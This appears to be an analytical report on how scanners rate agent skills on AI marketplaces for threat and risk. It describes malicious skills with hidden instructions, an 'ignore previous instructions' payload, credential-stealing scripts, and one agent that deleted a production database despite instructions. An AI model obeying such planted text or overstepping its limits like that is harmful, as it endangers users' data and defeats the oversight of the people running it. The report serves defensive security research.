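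The verdicts use the threat thresholds of 0.50 and 0.70. An exposure score (the study's name for the risk score) of 7 or more out of 10 counts as high or critical. The exposure score reflects how far the skill's capabilities reach and whether features of the agent, such as memory or autonomy, extend them. Metano Labs keeps the criteria and prompts secret, so outsiders can't check how the model is told to weigh any of this.

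### Verdict against exposure

The table shows how many listings have each combination. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share with a suspicious or malicious verdict.

| Exposure level | Benign | Suspicious | Malicious | All verdicts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 3,658 | 0% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 1,030 | 2.2% |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 872 | 14.6% |
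| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 749 | 25.1% |
| **All levels** | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 6,309 | 5.4% |

None of the 338 flagged listings had low exposure, whereas about 196 would have if verdicts and exposure were unrelated. All 206 malicious listings were in the top two exposure levels.

The reverse doesn't hold, since 1,306 of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure (four in five) were benign. Even at the critical level, three in four were benign. Exposure and threat are still related, as a critical listing was almost five times as likely to be flagged as the average one. But a reviewer who treated every high or critical listing as malware would usually be wrong. Reviewing only flagged listings would miss the 1,306 benign ones with high or critical exposure.

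Part of the link comes from skills that are little more than text. Almost half the sample, 3,128 listings, had an exposure score of exactly zero. These were mostly style guides, reference material and other written advice, which unsurprisingly get neither a threat verdict nor a high exposure score. The rest had a median of 7.1, so hardly any skills scored near the overall average of 3.44. The link remains without the zero-score listings. None of the 530 listings with low scores above zero was flagged, though about 56 would have been if the verdicts were spread evenly over the listings with any exposure.

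The most common risk finding, on 809 listings, was that sensitive data could cross a trust boundary. Most of these listings (628) combined access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". An ordinary email assistant has all three, because it reads the user's mail, some of the mail comes from strangers, and it can send replies. The finding means that data could be stolen, but Pandey and colleagues observed no leak. The next most common findings were instructions that give the agent more authority than the task needs (776 listings) and unvetted third-party components (703).

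A listing can have critical exposure without a single critical finding. The scanner rated only 2 of its 3,863 risk findings critical, yet 749 listings had critical exposure. A finding's severity describes one observation, while the exposure level depends on everything the skill can reach. This is reasonable for a measure of potential damage, but a user who opens a critical listing's report may find no obviously urgent problem.

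About a third of the listings with any sign of threat were offensive tools, which might not belong on the threat side of the table because they needn't be hostile to the person who installs them. A hacking kit needs commands and network access to work, so it will nearly always have high exposure. If offensive tools had their own label, the share of the sample with a threat signal might fall to roughly 3.6 percent, and the link between threat and exposure would be based on fewer cases. Pandey and colleagues don't publish the table without these tools, so it is hard to tell how strong the link is for skills that deceive their users.

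Moderation probably also lowers the measured malicious share of high-exposure listings. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill or Threat?* that marketplaces block some malicious skills before publication and remove others later, so researchers who collect public listings never see them.

### Opposite rankings for the two marketplaces

Which marketplace looks worse depends on the score. On ClawHub, 65.6 percent of the listings carried risk, against 39.0 percent on skillsmp. But only 3.6 percent of ClawHub's listings showed any sign of threat, against 6.6 percent on skillsmp. (These figures use slightly broader tests than the table. A listing carries risk if it has at least medium exposure or at least one risk finding from the scan of its files.)

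The difference in risk may come mostly from the kinds of skills each marketplace hosts rather than from its security checks. A marketplace with many text-only skills will have a lower share of risky ones even if it reviews skills carelessly, and skillsmp may have more text-only skills.

The difference in threat is less reliable. When Pandey and colleagues had covered only 862 ClawHub listings, the rate there was 6.3 percent, about the same as on skillsmp. They then added 1,500 more, chosen by download count, and the rate fell to 3.6 percent, which implies a rate of about 2 percent among the added listings. Because the rate depends so much on which listings are included, it is a poor basis for ranking marketplaces, and Pandey and colleagues draw no conclusion about either one's security. Publishers on skillsmp also average 4.1 listings each in the sample, against 1.7 on ClawHub, so a few prolific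 authors of hacking tools could raise its rate considerably.

Risk rose with popularity on both marketplaces, while threat showed no consistent pattern.

| Marketplace | Measure | Least popular band | Middle band | Most popular band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skillsmp | Risk | 35.5% | 38.0% | 42.6% |
| skillsmp | Threat | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| ClawHub | Risk | 62.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| ClawHub | Threat | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

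Risk probably rises with popularity because people prefer skills that do more, and those skills can also do more damage. Threat falls with popularity on ClawHub, perhaps because users avoid or report bad skills, but only the difference between the top and bottom bands is clear enough to take seriously. A user who picks a skill because it is popular therefore gets little assurance about the author's intentions and, on average, slightly more exposure to damage. The most popular skills of all could be different, since the sample excludes them.

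### Could the benign skills be undetected malware?

The 1,306 listings rated benign at the top two exposure levels matter only if most of them really are benign, because a scanner that missed a lot of malware would produce the same table. To check, reviewers read every file in 140 listings drawn at random from all 5,971 rated benign and found no missed threats.

The 5,971 listings rated benign could still include malicious ones, even though a sample of 140 contained none. If a share *m* of them were malicious, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − *m*)¹⁴⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *m* is 2.1 percent, which Pandey and colleagues give as the upper bound on the miss rate. Across 5,971 listings, that bound allows for about 126 missed threats, more than a third of the 338 that the scanner flagged.

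The bound also covers the benign listings as a whole, most of which have low exposure. Pandey and colleagues don't report the exposure levels of the 140, but a random draw would include only about 31 with high or critical exposure. The table applies the same calculation to each group separately.

| Exposure of the benign listings | Listings | Expected among the 140 | Upper bound on miss rate | Missed threats at that rate |
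|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 86 | 3.4% | 125 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 24 | 11.7% | 118 |
| High or critical | 1,306 | 31 | 9.2% | 120 |
| All | 5,971 | 140 | 2.1% | 126 |

The group figures don't add up to the total because each row gives the worst case for that group alone. For the listings that matter most, the bound is about 9 percent, more than four times the published figure.

Even so, the main result holds up. If 120 of the 1,306 were malicious, 1,186 of the 1,621 listings at the top two levels would still be benign, or 73 percent instead of 81. Benign listings would stop being the majority only if nearly 500 of the 1,306 were missed threats, and in that case the chance of reading 31 of the 1,306 and finding none would be less than one in a million. With little extra work, the reviewers could lower the upper bound on the malicious share to about 3 percent, if they read 100 listings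 from this group and again found no threats.

All of this assumes that the reviewers can recognise malice. They did report possible threats, and the lead reviewer rejected two plausible claims after checking the files. One concerned code that seemed to fingerprint the user's device but only generated a random identifier. The other concerned a script that gave itself an administrator session, although it already ran with the same privileges. Both rejections seem sensible, but accepting both claims would have raised the overall bound from 2.1 percent to about 4.4 percent.

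No listing with a threat verdict had low exposure, but the check does not rule out malicious skills at that level. About 86 of the 140 probably came from there, so up to 125 of the 3,658 low-exposure listings could still be threats.

Much less is known about the 338 flagged listings. Reviewers were checking 410 listings from one of the marketplaces, 91 of them flagged, but had not finished when the paper was written. Pandey and colleagues therefore do not report precision, the share of flagged listings that are really malicious. They note that their 5.4 percent is close to the 5.2 percent that Liu, Wang and colleagues found earlier, and call this weak evidence. It is very weak, because the earlier figure was based on severe patterns in the files, not confirmed malice.

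If some of the 315 flagged listings at the top two levels are false alarms, the benign majority there is even larger than it seems, but the claim that malicious skills have high exposure would lose some of its support. A scanner that sometimes flags skills as malicious because they have wide access would produce false alarms among the high-exposure listings. The much simpler scanners in the ramimac.me benchmark often made that mistake.

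### ClawHub's scanners and the missing risk warnings

Data from Koc and colleagues allow a rough comparison of threat and risk, though they didn't set out to measure the two separately. Their snapshot of ClawHub from 31 May 2026 contains the latest public version of 67,453 skills. For each skill, they recorded ClawHub's verdict and the results of VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and a simple check for dangerous patterns in the text and code. VirusTotal's results are closer to a threat score because it mostly looks for known malware, while SkillSpector's warnings are closer to a risk score.

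| ClawHub verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by pattern check | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Both studies happen to count 206 malicious skills, but they are not the same skills. Pandey and colleagues found theirs among 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, or 3.3 percent. Koc and colleagues' 206 are 0.3 percent of a far larger set, all from ClawHub, and a different system judged them.

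The studies also use "suspicious" differently. Pandey and colleagues use it for a middling threat score, which 2.1 percent of their listings received. ClawHub's label is broader and doesn't require any sign of abuse, and it applies to 37.8 percent of ClawHub's skills. SkillSpector's high rate on suspicious skills therefore mostly reflects agreement between two measures of risk.

The scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three. For every pair of scanners, agreement was only slightly better than chance.

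The ClawHub data strongly support Pandey and colleagues on one point. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, and only 14 of them had a malicious verdict. The others include granola, a legitimate meeting-notes skill that got the maximum score of 100.

In Pandey and colleagues' sample, every malicious listing had high or critical exposure, but on ClawHub only 14 of the 206 malicious skills had any risk warning. If SkillSpector measures potential damage, this would suggest that most malicious skills are harmless, which can't be right for skills that carry working malware.

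### What the scanners read

Koc and colleagues explain the puzzle by what each tool examines. VirusTotal checks the files that come with a skill, so it can find a password stealer hidden in one of them. According to the paper, SkillSpector as ClawHub uses it examines the instructions, declared capabilities and available metadata. If an attacker writes bland instructions and puts the malware in a separate file, SkillSpector would find little to flag. The model that Pandey and colleagues used reads both the instructions and the files, so the same file could raise both the threat score and the exposure score.

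This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because SkillSpector can read code. NVIDIA says its checks include tracing how data moves through a program and looking for signatures of known malware. The documentation of OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a tool for running these scanners, describes csv-summarizer, a skill that a security firm wrote as a deliberately malicious test case. The skill claims to summarise a spreadsheet but also prints all the user's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. SkillSpector found a serious problem in the skill's script, while Cisco's scanner found nothing. But SkillSpector still gave the skill a score of only 31, less than a third of its score for the legitimate skill granola.

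Gao and colleagues partly tested how SkillSpector handles malicious skills. They gave three scanners the SKILL.md files of 350 skills that an earlier benchmark had labelled malicious, and compared the reports for the 317 skills where all three produced usable results. They sorted the findings into types of attack, such as running code or tampering with dependencies, and counted each type once per skill, which gave 828 items across the three scanners. Cisco's scanner reported 582 of them, and SkillSpector reported at most 194, by subtraction. Only 48 came from SkillSpector alone.

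All three scanners had the same text, so missing files can't explain why SkillSpector reported fewer types of attack. It may be less sensitive to malicious instructions, or its categories may fit Gao and colleagues' types less well. The test doesn't show how SkillSpector would perform with the scripts included.

A simpler explanation is that SkillSpector never finished scanning many of the malicious skills. Clean skills averaged 1.9 SkillSpector issues, so it is odd that 192 of the 206 malicious ones had none, even if the malware was in another file. A failed or missing scan could produce the same zero, and SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills in the data, enough to include all 192. Koc and colleagues write that most malicious skills fall outside its "resolved semantic-advisory surface", which might refer to this. Anyone could settle the question by counting the malicious skills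 with no SkillSpector result in the released data. If most of the 192 have none, the 6.8 percent is almost no evidence of how risky malicious skills are.

The verdict process may also make VirusTotal look better than it is. OpenClaw explains that the model giving the verdict receives the output of all three scanners and treats SkillSpector's findings as advice. In its example, the model rated a skill with 173 SkillSpector findings only suspicious. If the model gives more weight to reports of known malware, skills that VirusTotal flags will more often get a malicious verdict, and VirusTotal will then seem to have detected them.

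The model doesn't simply copy VirusTotal, though. It gave a malicious verdict to only 150 of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged. One skill, agent-tinman, stayed at suspicious pending human review, even though VirusTotal had flagged it and it contained text telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

These results may already be out of date. The July 2026 version of ClawScan includes a configuration that, according to its documentation, matches what ClawHub runs in production. That configuration lists SkillSpector and the pattern check but not VirusTotal. If the model no longer receives VirusTotal's results, a new snapshot could produce quite different results.

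The two studies therefore don't conflict as much as their figures suggest. Pandey and colleagues' model read whole skills and gave every listing an exposure score, while SkillSpector may have missed the relevant files or not run at all. Neither failure would be a reason to think that malicious skills can do little damage. At most, the ClawHub figures show that a risk score's accuracy depends on how much of the skill the scanner examines.

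### One model, two scores

A more serious doubt about Pandey and colleagues' table is that the same model judges threat and risk in the same reading. People who rate several qualities at once tend to let one impression influence all their ratings, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of related effects in language models, so it mainly has its models judge one criterion at a time. A model that has just found a hidden instruction might rate the skill's access more severely than it otherwise would.

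Counting each finding towards only one score and leaving a skill's capabilities out of its threat score prevent double counting, but one strong impression of a skill can still lead to two findings.

The size of any effect is uncertain, but essay marking gives a rough idea. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that language models' ratings of different traits in an essay had an average correlation of 0.26 after allowing for real differences in quality. In a further test on essays that two people had also rated, this remaining correlation, or halo, ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 across individual models, and none exceeded the higher of the two people's figures.

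Even if threat and exposure were unrelated and a halo of this size created the whole link between them, some flagged listings should have had low exposure. If the underlying scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 would leave about 125 of the 338 flagged listings with low exposure, and a correlation of 0.58 would leave about 40, but there were none. Skills differ from essays, and a security model might have a much stronger halo, but an effect of the usual size doesn't seem to be enough to explain the result.

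Two other explanations probably contribute more. One is that the model bases both scores on the same understanding of the skill. If it overlooks a script that uploads the user's files, it will report neither the theft nor the access, and if it misreads a harmless script as an upload, it may report both. Such errors would move both scores in the same direction even if the model weighed threat and risk separately.

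The other explanation is that the link is partly real. A model will rarely rate a skill as malicious unless it identifies something harmful that the skill does, and doing harm usually requires access. A thief who writes a skill also has good reason to target something valuable. The note-tidying skill shows that malice with low exposure is possible, but it may be rare because attackers have so little to gain from it.

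A better test would use a different model for each score, with neither given the other's findings. If there were still no low-exposure cases among the flagged listings, a halo within one model couldn't be the reason. Including skills with known answers, such as the note-tidying skill and the honest backup tool, would also help, because separate models can still make the same mistake. Outsiders can't easily run this test on the original sample because Pandey and colleagues withhold the listings' names and threat verdicts.

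Their other result is less vulnerable to this problem, because a halo effect makes two scores more alike and so can't explain 1,306 listings where one score is high and the other is low. If anything, scoring with separate models would produce more of these listings.

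## How repeatable and accurate are the scores?

Repeatability, agreement and accuracy each need separate evidence, because a scanner can repeat the same wrong answer and two scanners can agree because they make the same mistake. Researchers have tested all three for threat scores, at least roughly. There is much less evidence for risk scores, and most of it comes from work on CVSS.

### Scanning the same listing twice

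Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 listings and got the same verdict 84 percent of the time, so about 14 verdicts changed. With so few repeats, the true rate could plausibly be from 75 to 90 percent. Most of the changes were to listings that already looked suspicious and had scores near a threshold.

A score of 0.69 gives a verdict of suspicious and 0.71 gives malicious, but the difference between them may be noise. The study doesn't report how much scores varied between scans. Suppose a listing's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A listing that averages 0.71 would then fall below the malicious threshold in about 42 percent of scans, and one that averages 0.69 would reach it equally often. A listing that averages 0.90 would almost never change verdict. A reader who sees only the word "malicious" can't tell how likely the verdict is to change on another scan.

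Two benign listings became flagged on the second scan. Pandey and colleagues conclude that benign labels are about 98 percent consistent, apparently by dividing those two by all 89 repeats. If only half of the 89 were benign to begin with, the figure would be nearer 96 percent. Even at 98 percent, a second scan of all 5,971 benign listings would newly flag about 120, more than a third as many as the 338 flagged the first time. That estimate rests on only two cases, but the direction of the changes matters because the company generally applies increases in severity automatically and holds every decrease for human review. This policy is cautious, but under it repeated scanning would tend to increase the number of flagged listings even if no skill changed.

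These figures cover verdicts only. Pandey and colleagues give no equivalent for the exposure score.

Other studies also find that language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues classified 200 skills more than once, using the least random model setting. Eleven classifications changed between identical runs, and 18 changed when the researchers reworded the prompt. In all, 22 of the 200 skills had unstable classifications.

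Single findings can vary more between runs than verdicts do. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had models look for vulnerabilities in the same JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 findings by Claude that Snyk's own code analyser also reports, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that the analyser didn't report, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in only one. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells the analyser, and a finding it doesn't report isn't necessarily wrong. Still, a risk score that adds up many minor findings will probably change more between scans than one that depends on a few obvious ones.

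Scanners that apply only fixed rules avoid this problem, but that says nothing about their accuracy.

### Reading the files and watching one run

Pandey and colleagues also compared two methods on the same listings. One model read each skill's files, and another judged the record of a single run in an isolated environment. A method flagged a listing for threat if its own score reached 0.50, and for risk if it had at least one finding. The last row, calculated from the others, shows how many listings both methods would have flagged if their results were unrelated.

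| Flagged by | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Reading the files only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Watching the run only | 33 | 708 |
| Either method | 336 | 3,339 |
| Both, if unrelated | 2 | 703 |

The overlap is larger than chance would produce, but small. Only 3 percent of the listings flagged for threat were also flagged for risk, and 29 percent of those flagged for risk were also flagged for threat.

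Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each method can observe. The files show everything a skill might do, including code that runs only under rare conditions. In one group of listings, a setup script writes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but no instruction mentions the script, so a test run never starts it. About half of all listings could use a shell, but only about one in twelve did so when run. A test run shows where data went and what the agent did with vague instructions, which a reader of the files can only guess.

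The kinds of risk each method found fit this explanation. Reading the files found unvetted outside components in 703 listings, while watching the runs found them in only one. Reading the files also found instructions that give the agent too much authority more often (776 against 182). Watching the runs more often found harm that spreads beyond the component where it starts (730 against 526).

Pandey and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the methods are two noisy measurements of one quantity. Random errors around a shared target wouldn't make one method find far more of one problem and far less of another. A simple calculation for threat supports them. Reading the files flagged 11 of the 44 listings that the runs flagged, or a quarter. If both methods were independent searches for the same threats, the 303 listings flagged from their files would also be about a quarter of the total,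 which would put the total at roughly 1,200, almost a fifth of the sample. The hand check of benign listings makes a number that high very unlikely. (The calculation also assumes that every flag is correct, which is doubtful, since two of the three threat patterns reported from the runs are known to cause false alarms.)

Some of the disagreement may come from using different models, though, rather than from the difference between reading and running, because a Claude model read the files and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the runs for most listings. Most listings ran only once and had no matching run without the skill. In the smaller group that did, the agent used a shell and read its environment settings even when no skill was loaded, so some of the behaviour recorded in the runs may be unrelated to the skill.

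Disagreement between these methods therefore doesn't measure error. A reviewer should keep both sets of findings and shouldn't dismiss a threat found in the files just because it didn't appear in one test run.

### MalSkillBench

Measuring accuracy requires skills whose correct labels are already known. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. (It is one of the sources for Malicious SkillBench, the similarly named collection described earlier.) Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real marketplaces and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. For the other 3,214, the researchers had a language model insert known attacks into legitimate skills. The model had been altered so that it wouldn't refuse.

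An agent then ran each generated skill in an isolated environment. The researchers kept the skill if the system records showed the intended harm or if a second model was confident that the harm had occurred. Attacks written as plain instructions leave few traces in those records, so their labels depend mostly on the second model. These attacks also counted if the agent noticed and refused them. Two reviewers checked 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label.

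The table gives recall as well as precision. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags. The last column is calculated from the published results, as explained below.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False alarms on 4,000 benign skills | Precision if 0.16% of skills are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 99.5% | 21.6% | 4 | 26% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 93.2% | 28.7% | 82 | 2.2% |
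| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.6% | 86.6% | 620 | 0.9% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 80.5% | 98.4% | 937 | 0.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 78.5% | 35.6% | 384 | 0.6% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | 76.2% | 18.6% | 229 | 0.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 71.4% | 92.7% | 1,465 | 0.4% |
| SkillScan | 70.0% | 14.5% | 244 | 0.4% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | 67.3% | 28.7% | 548 | 0.3% |
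| LLM Guard | 59.1% | 44.6% | 1,215 | 0.2% |
| SkillScan-Security | 56.6% | 84.0% | 2,542 | 0.2% |
| Skill Security Scan | 28.5% | 8.7% | 858 | 0.1% |

No scanner combines high recall with few false alarms. Snyk Agent Scan is usually right when it flags a skill but misses seven in ten malicious ones. Sentry's scanner misses almost no malicious skills but flags nearly a quarter of the benign ones. Guo and colleagues say this is because benign and malicious skills often show the same signs.

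### Why high precision can collapse in a marketplace

Snyk Agent Scan's 93.2 percent precision comes from a test in which half the skills were malicious. Precision depends heavily on that share:

precision = (recall × m) / (recall × m + f × (1 − m))

Here *m* is the malicious share and *f* is the share of benign skills that the scanner wrongly flags. For Snyk, *f* is 82 out of 4,000, or 2.05 percent.

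If 0.16 percent of 100,000 skills are malicious, the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in two marketplaces, then 160 are malicious and the scanner flags about 46 of them. It also flags 2.05 percent of the other 99,840, which is about 2,047 false alarms. Only about 46 of the 2,093 flagged skills, or 2.2 percent, are therefore malicious. If 2 percent of all skills were malicious, about 22 percent of the flagged skills would be malicious.

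A flag is still useful for deciding what to review, because a flagged skill is about 14 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. But it is a poor reason to accuse anyone, because most flags are wrong. The scanner made 82 false alarms on the 4,000 benign skills, and at this base rate and recall, it would have to make fewer than 2 for even half of its flags to be right.

VirusTotal's much better result is probably inflated, because the benign skills came from ClawHub and had already passed its security screening, which relied partly on VirusTotal. Skills that VirusTotal would flag were therefore less likely to be in the set. In the ClawHub data described earlier, VirusTotal flagged 4.4 percent of the skills with a clean verdict. At that rate, its precision in the calculation drops from 26 percent to under 1 percent.

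Recall also depends on the mix of attacks. Between the full benchmark and its 703 real-world skills, VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6 to 87.9 percent and Snyk's from 28.7 to 77.2 percent, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls from 86.6 to 74.0 percent. Two accounts published 569 of the real-world skills, and most of the 703 ask the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, which VirusTotal and Snyk are good at recognising. The real-world results are therefore more useful to a buyer who expects more of the same campaign, while the full benchmark is more useful to one who worries about hidden instructions. On the full benchmark, AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2 percent of attacks in code but only 74.8 percent of attacks in plain instructions.

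### Different tests, different answers

The Cisco scanner's results without a language model depended heavily on the test. Its recall was 35.6 percent in MalSkillBench. Truong-Le and colleagues measured 91 percent recall, but with false alarms on 33 of 60 benign skills. Wang and colleagues measured 2.5 percent recall, with false alarms on 1.1 percent of benign skills. The tests used different skills and settings, and Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction text, so it could not find malware in a separate script.

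Wang and colleagues also trained simple detectors. The best one wrongly flagged 9.4 percent of benign skills from sources covered by the training data, but 62.4 percent of those from new sources, apparently because it treated unfamiliar writing conventions as a sign of malice.

Accuracy also depends on which language model the scanner uses. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), by the developers of AI-Infra-Guard, reports that their scanner achieves an F1 above 0.98 on their own benchmark with the best models. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), Yang, Ying and colleagues independently tested the same scanner and got an F1 of 0.79 with one model and 0.16 with another.

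Yang and colleagues also reviewed the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and agreed on only 95. They agreed on 148 of 193 distinct real-world skills from MalSkillBench. They counted a skill as malicious only if its author meant to compromise the user, and classed the rest as benign, risky or suspicious. If they are right, the 0.16 percent used above should be about 0.10 percent, and Snyk's calculated precision would fall to 1.4 percent. Their review doesn't settle which labels are right, since the earlier team had also run the skills and read the logs, but it shows that experts can disagree about intent even after careful investigation.

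The best detector tested, skill-vetter, missed 7.0 percent of malicious skills and flagged 6.3 percent of benign ones. The test excluded risky and suspicious skills because the detectors have no separate label for them. This makes the comparison fairer but also easier, because a threat score is most likely to misjudge non-malicious skills with dangerous behaviour.

The error analysis supports scoring threat and risk separately. Many false alarms came from detectors treating access to credentials or ordinary vulnerabilities as malice. In some misses, the detector found the malicious behaviour but rated its severity too low to block the skill.

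Newer methods may do considerably better. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a harmful effect disappears when the skill is turned off, and whether the advertised task needs that effect. On SkillTrustBench, it caught 96.1 percent of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.15 percent of benign ones, compared with 43 to 54 percent for other scanners based on language models or agents. Even so, if 0.16 percent of skills are malicious, fewer than 4 in 100 of its flags would be correct.

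### No answer key for damage

There seems to be no equivalent of MalSkillBench for risk scores. A test can show that a skill stole a planted password, but not whether its potential damage is 7.1 or 6.1, because that depends on the user's machine and on how much weight each kind of loss deserves. The closest substitute is research on CVSS, which has detailed written rules and years of use.

Even with those rules, people often disagree. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common vulnerabilities under version 3.1. On every vulnerability tested, the users split roughly 60 to 40 over Scope, which records whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. Version 4.0 dropped Scope. About 30 percent of the users had never read the official documentation. Users who consulted it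 while rating did better, but years of experience made no measurable difference.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68 percent of them changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed level, 27 up and 24 down. Everyday ratings are probably more consistent, because the researchers chose cases they expected to cause disagreement, and half of the repeated ratings were of minor weaknesses that arguably shouldn't get a CVSS score.

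Language models' errors are less balanced. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 real vulnerability reports whose scores had been agreed between the software vendor and the reporter. At best, a model chose the correct severity level for 49.6 percent of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been correct for 39.2 percent. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45 percent of the reports. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity cases.

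Feng and colleagues give a convincing reason, which is that a high rating needs only one plausible route to serious damage, while a low rating requires evidence that no such route exists. Reports rarely contain that evidence. The models also treated what an attacker might do later as if the report had demonstrated it. All eight models, including GPT-4o, are now old, but a frontier model made the same kind of mistake in a small follow-up.

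If exposure scores for skills have the same upward bias, some of Pandey and colleagues' 1,306 benign listings with high or critical exposure belong in a lower band. Their model gave almost half the sample a score of zero, so it can evidently identify harmless skills. The bias would more likely affect skills with some access, where the model has to predict what could go wrong.

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had six models rate over 31,000 published vulnerabilities. GPT-5, the best overall, was right 89 percent of the time about whether an attack requires user interaction, but only 72 percent of the time about the privileges an attacker needs and 76 percent about loss of confidentiality. Combining the models' answers improved accuracy only slightly because they tended to fail on the same vulnerabilities, often ones whose descriptions left out something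 important.

In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), an untrained small model wrote scores that matched its own ratings in only 3.4 percent of cases, because it did the arithmetic badly. A scanner can easily avoid this error by having the model choose the ratings and ordinary code calculate the score. This makes the score consistent with the ratings, but not necessarily more accurate. In this test, the calculated scores were further from the official ones, on average, than the scores the model wrote.

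The threat score is backed by better evidence, although much of it is unfavourable. Researchers have tested many scanners on thousands of labelled skills, so a user can estimate how often a flag will be wrong. Nobody has done this for Pandey and colleagues' exposure score, or apparently for AIVSS. The facts behind a risk score are often easier to check than intent, since a reviewer can open the files and see whether a skill runs shell commands or reads credentials. However, the step from those facts to a number remains untested.

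## How are the findings mapped onto the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS?

Scanners attach category codes to their findings, mostly from the OWASP lists or MITRE ATLAS. A security team should be able to use these codes to merge reports from several scanners, look up the usual remedy and count how often each problem occurs. That works only if everyone uses each code the same way, and scanners often don't. The codes also fit the split between threat and risk only loosely, because OWASP and MITRE designed their categories for other purposes.

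### The OWASP Agentic Top 10

OWASP's Agentic Top 10 covers AI agents in general, not only skills. The 2026 edition came out on 9 December 2025. Its category names are short and open to interpretation, so when Kumar and colleagues applied the list to the events in their Agent Incident Registry, they wrote down the minimum evidence required for each code. The table paraphrases their rules.

| Code | Name | Minimum evidence in the registry |
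|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Instructions or content from an attacker redirect the agent |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within the privileges it has |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Abuse of credentials, identity, delegated authority or inherited privileges |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A hostile, compromised or altered skill, server, package, model or update |
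| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Code or commands run where they should not have been able to run |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored context affects what the agent does later |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody injects, fakes, replays, intercepts or alters a message between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A fault spreads beyond its origin to other agents, sessions or workflows |
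| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and takes the decisive step |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its function or authorised scope |

The list mixes attacks, weaknesses and consequences. Agent Goal Hijack is an attack, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication is a weakness that could exist for years before anyone used it, and Cascading Failures is a consequence of another failure. A single event can easily fall under all three codes, for instance if a faked message diverts one agent and that agent's mistakes then spread to others. Of the 451 registry records within the list's scope, 350 have more than one code, and the average is 2.14.

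The codes don't show whether anyone meant harm, either. Under the registry's rules, Rogue Agents (ASI10) covers both agents that attackers operate and agents that overstep their limits without any attacker. The Replit agent that deleted a production database could reasonably go under ASI02, because it used a tool it was allowed to use, or under ASI10, because its instructions forbade any changes. A reader couldn't tell from either code that the incident had no attacker.

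AIVSS has its own list of ten, which OWASP calls the agentic AI core security risks. A team that uses AIVSS for scores and the Agentic Top 10 for categories therefore has to work with two sets of names from the same organisation.

### The OWASP list for skills

The Agentic Skills Top 10 is newer and less settled. OWASP gives every category a severity label in the version 0.5 whitepaper of June 2026. The last column of the table roughly shows where each problem lies.

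| Code | Name in version 0.5 | Severity label | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST01 | Malicious Skills | Critical | The author's intentions |
| AST02 | Supply Chain Compromise | Critical | Registries, accounts and dependencies |
| AST03 | Over-Privileged Skills | High | The access a skill receives |
| AST04 | Insecure Metadata | High | The listing's name, description and declared permissions |
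| AST05 | Unsafe Deserialization | High | The software that loads a skill's files |
| AST06 | Weak Isolation | High | The machine or agent that runs the skill |
| AST07 | Update Drift | Medium | Missing patches or unchecked updates |
| AST08 | Poor Scanning | Medium | The scanner |
| AST09 | No Governance | Medium | The organisation that uses the skill |
| AST10 | Cross-Platform Reuse | Medium | Moving skills between platforms |

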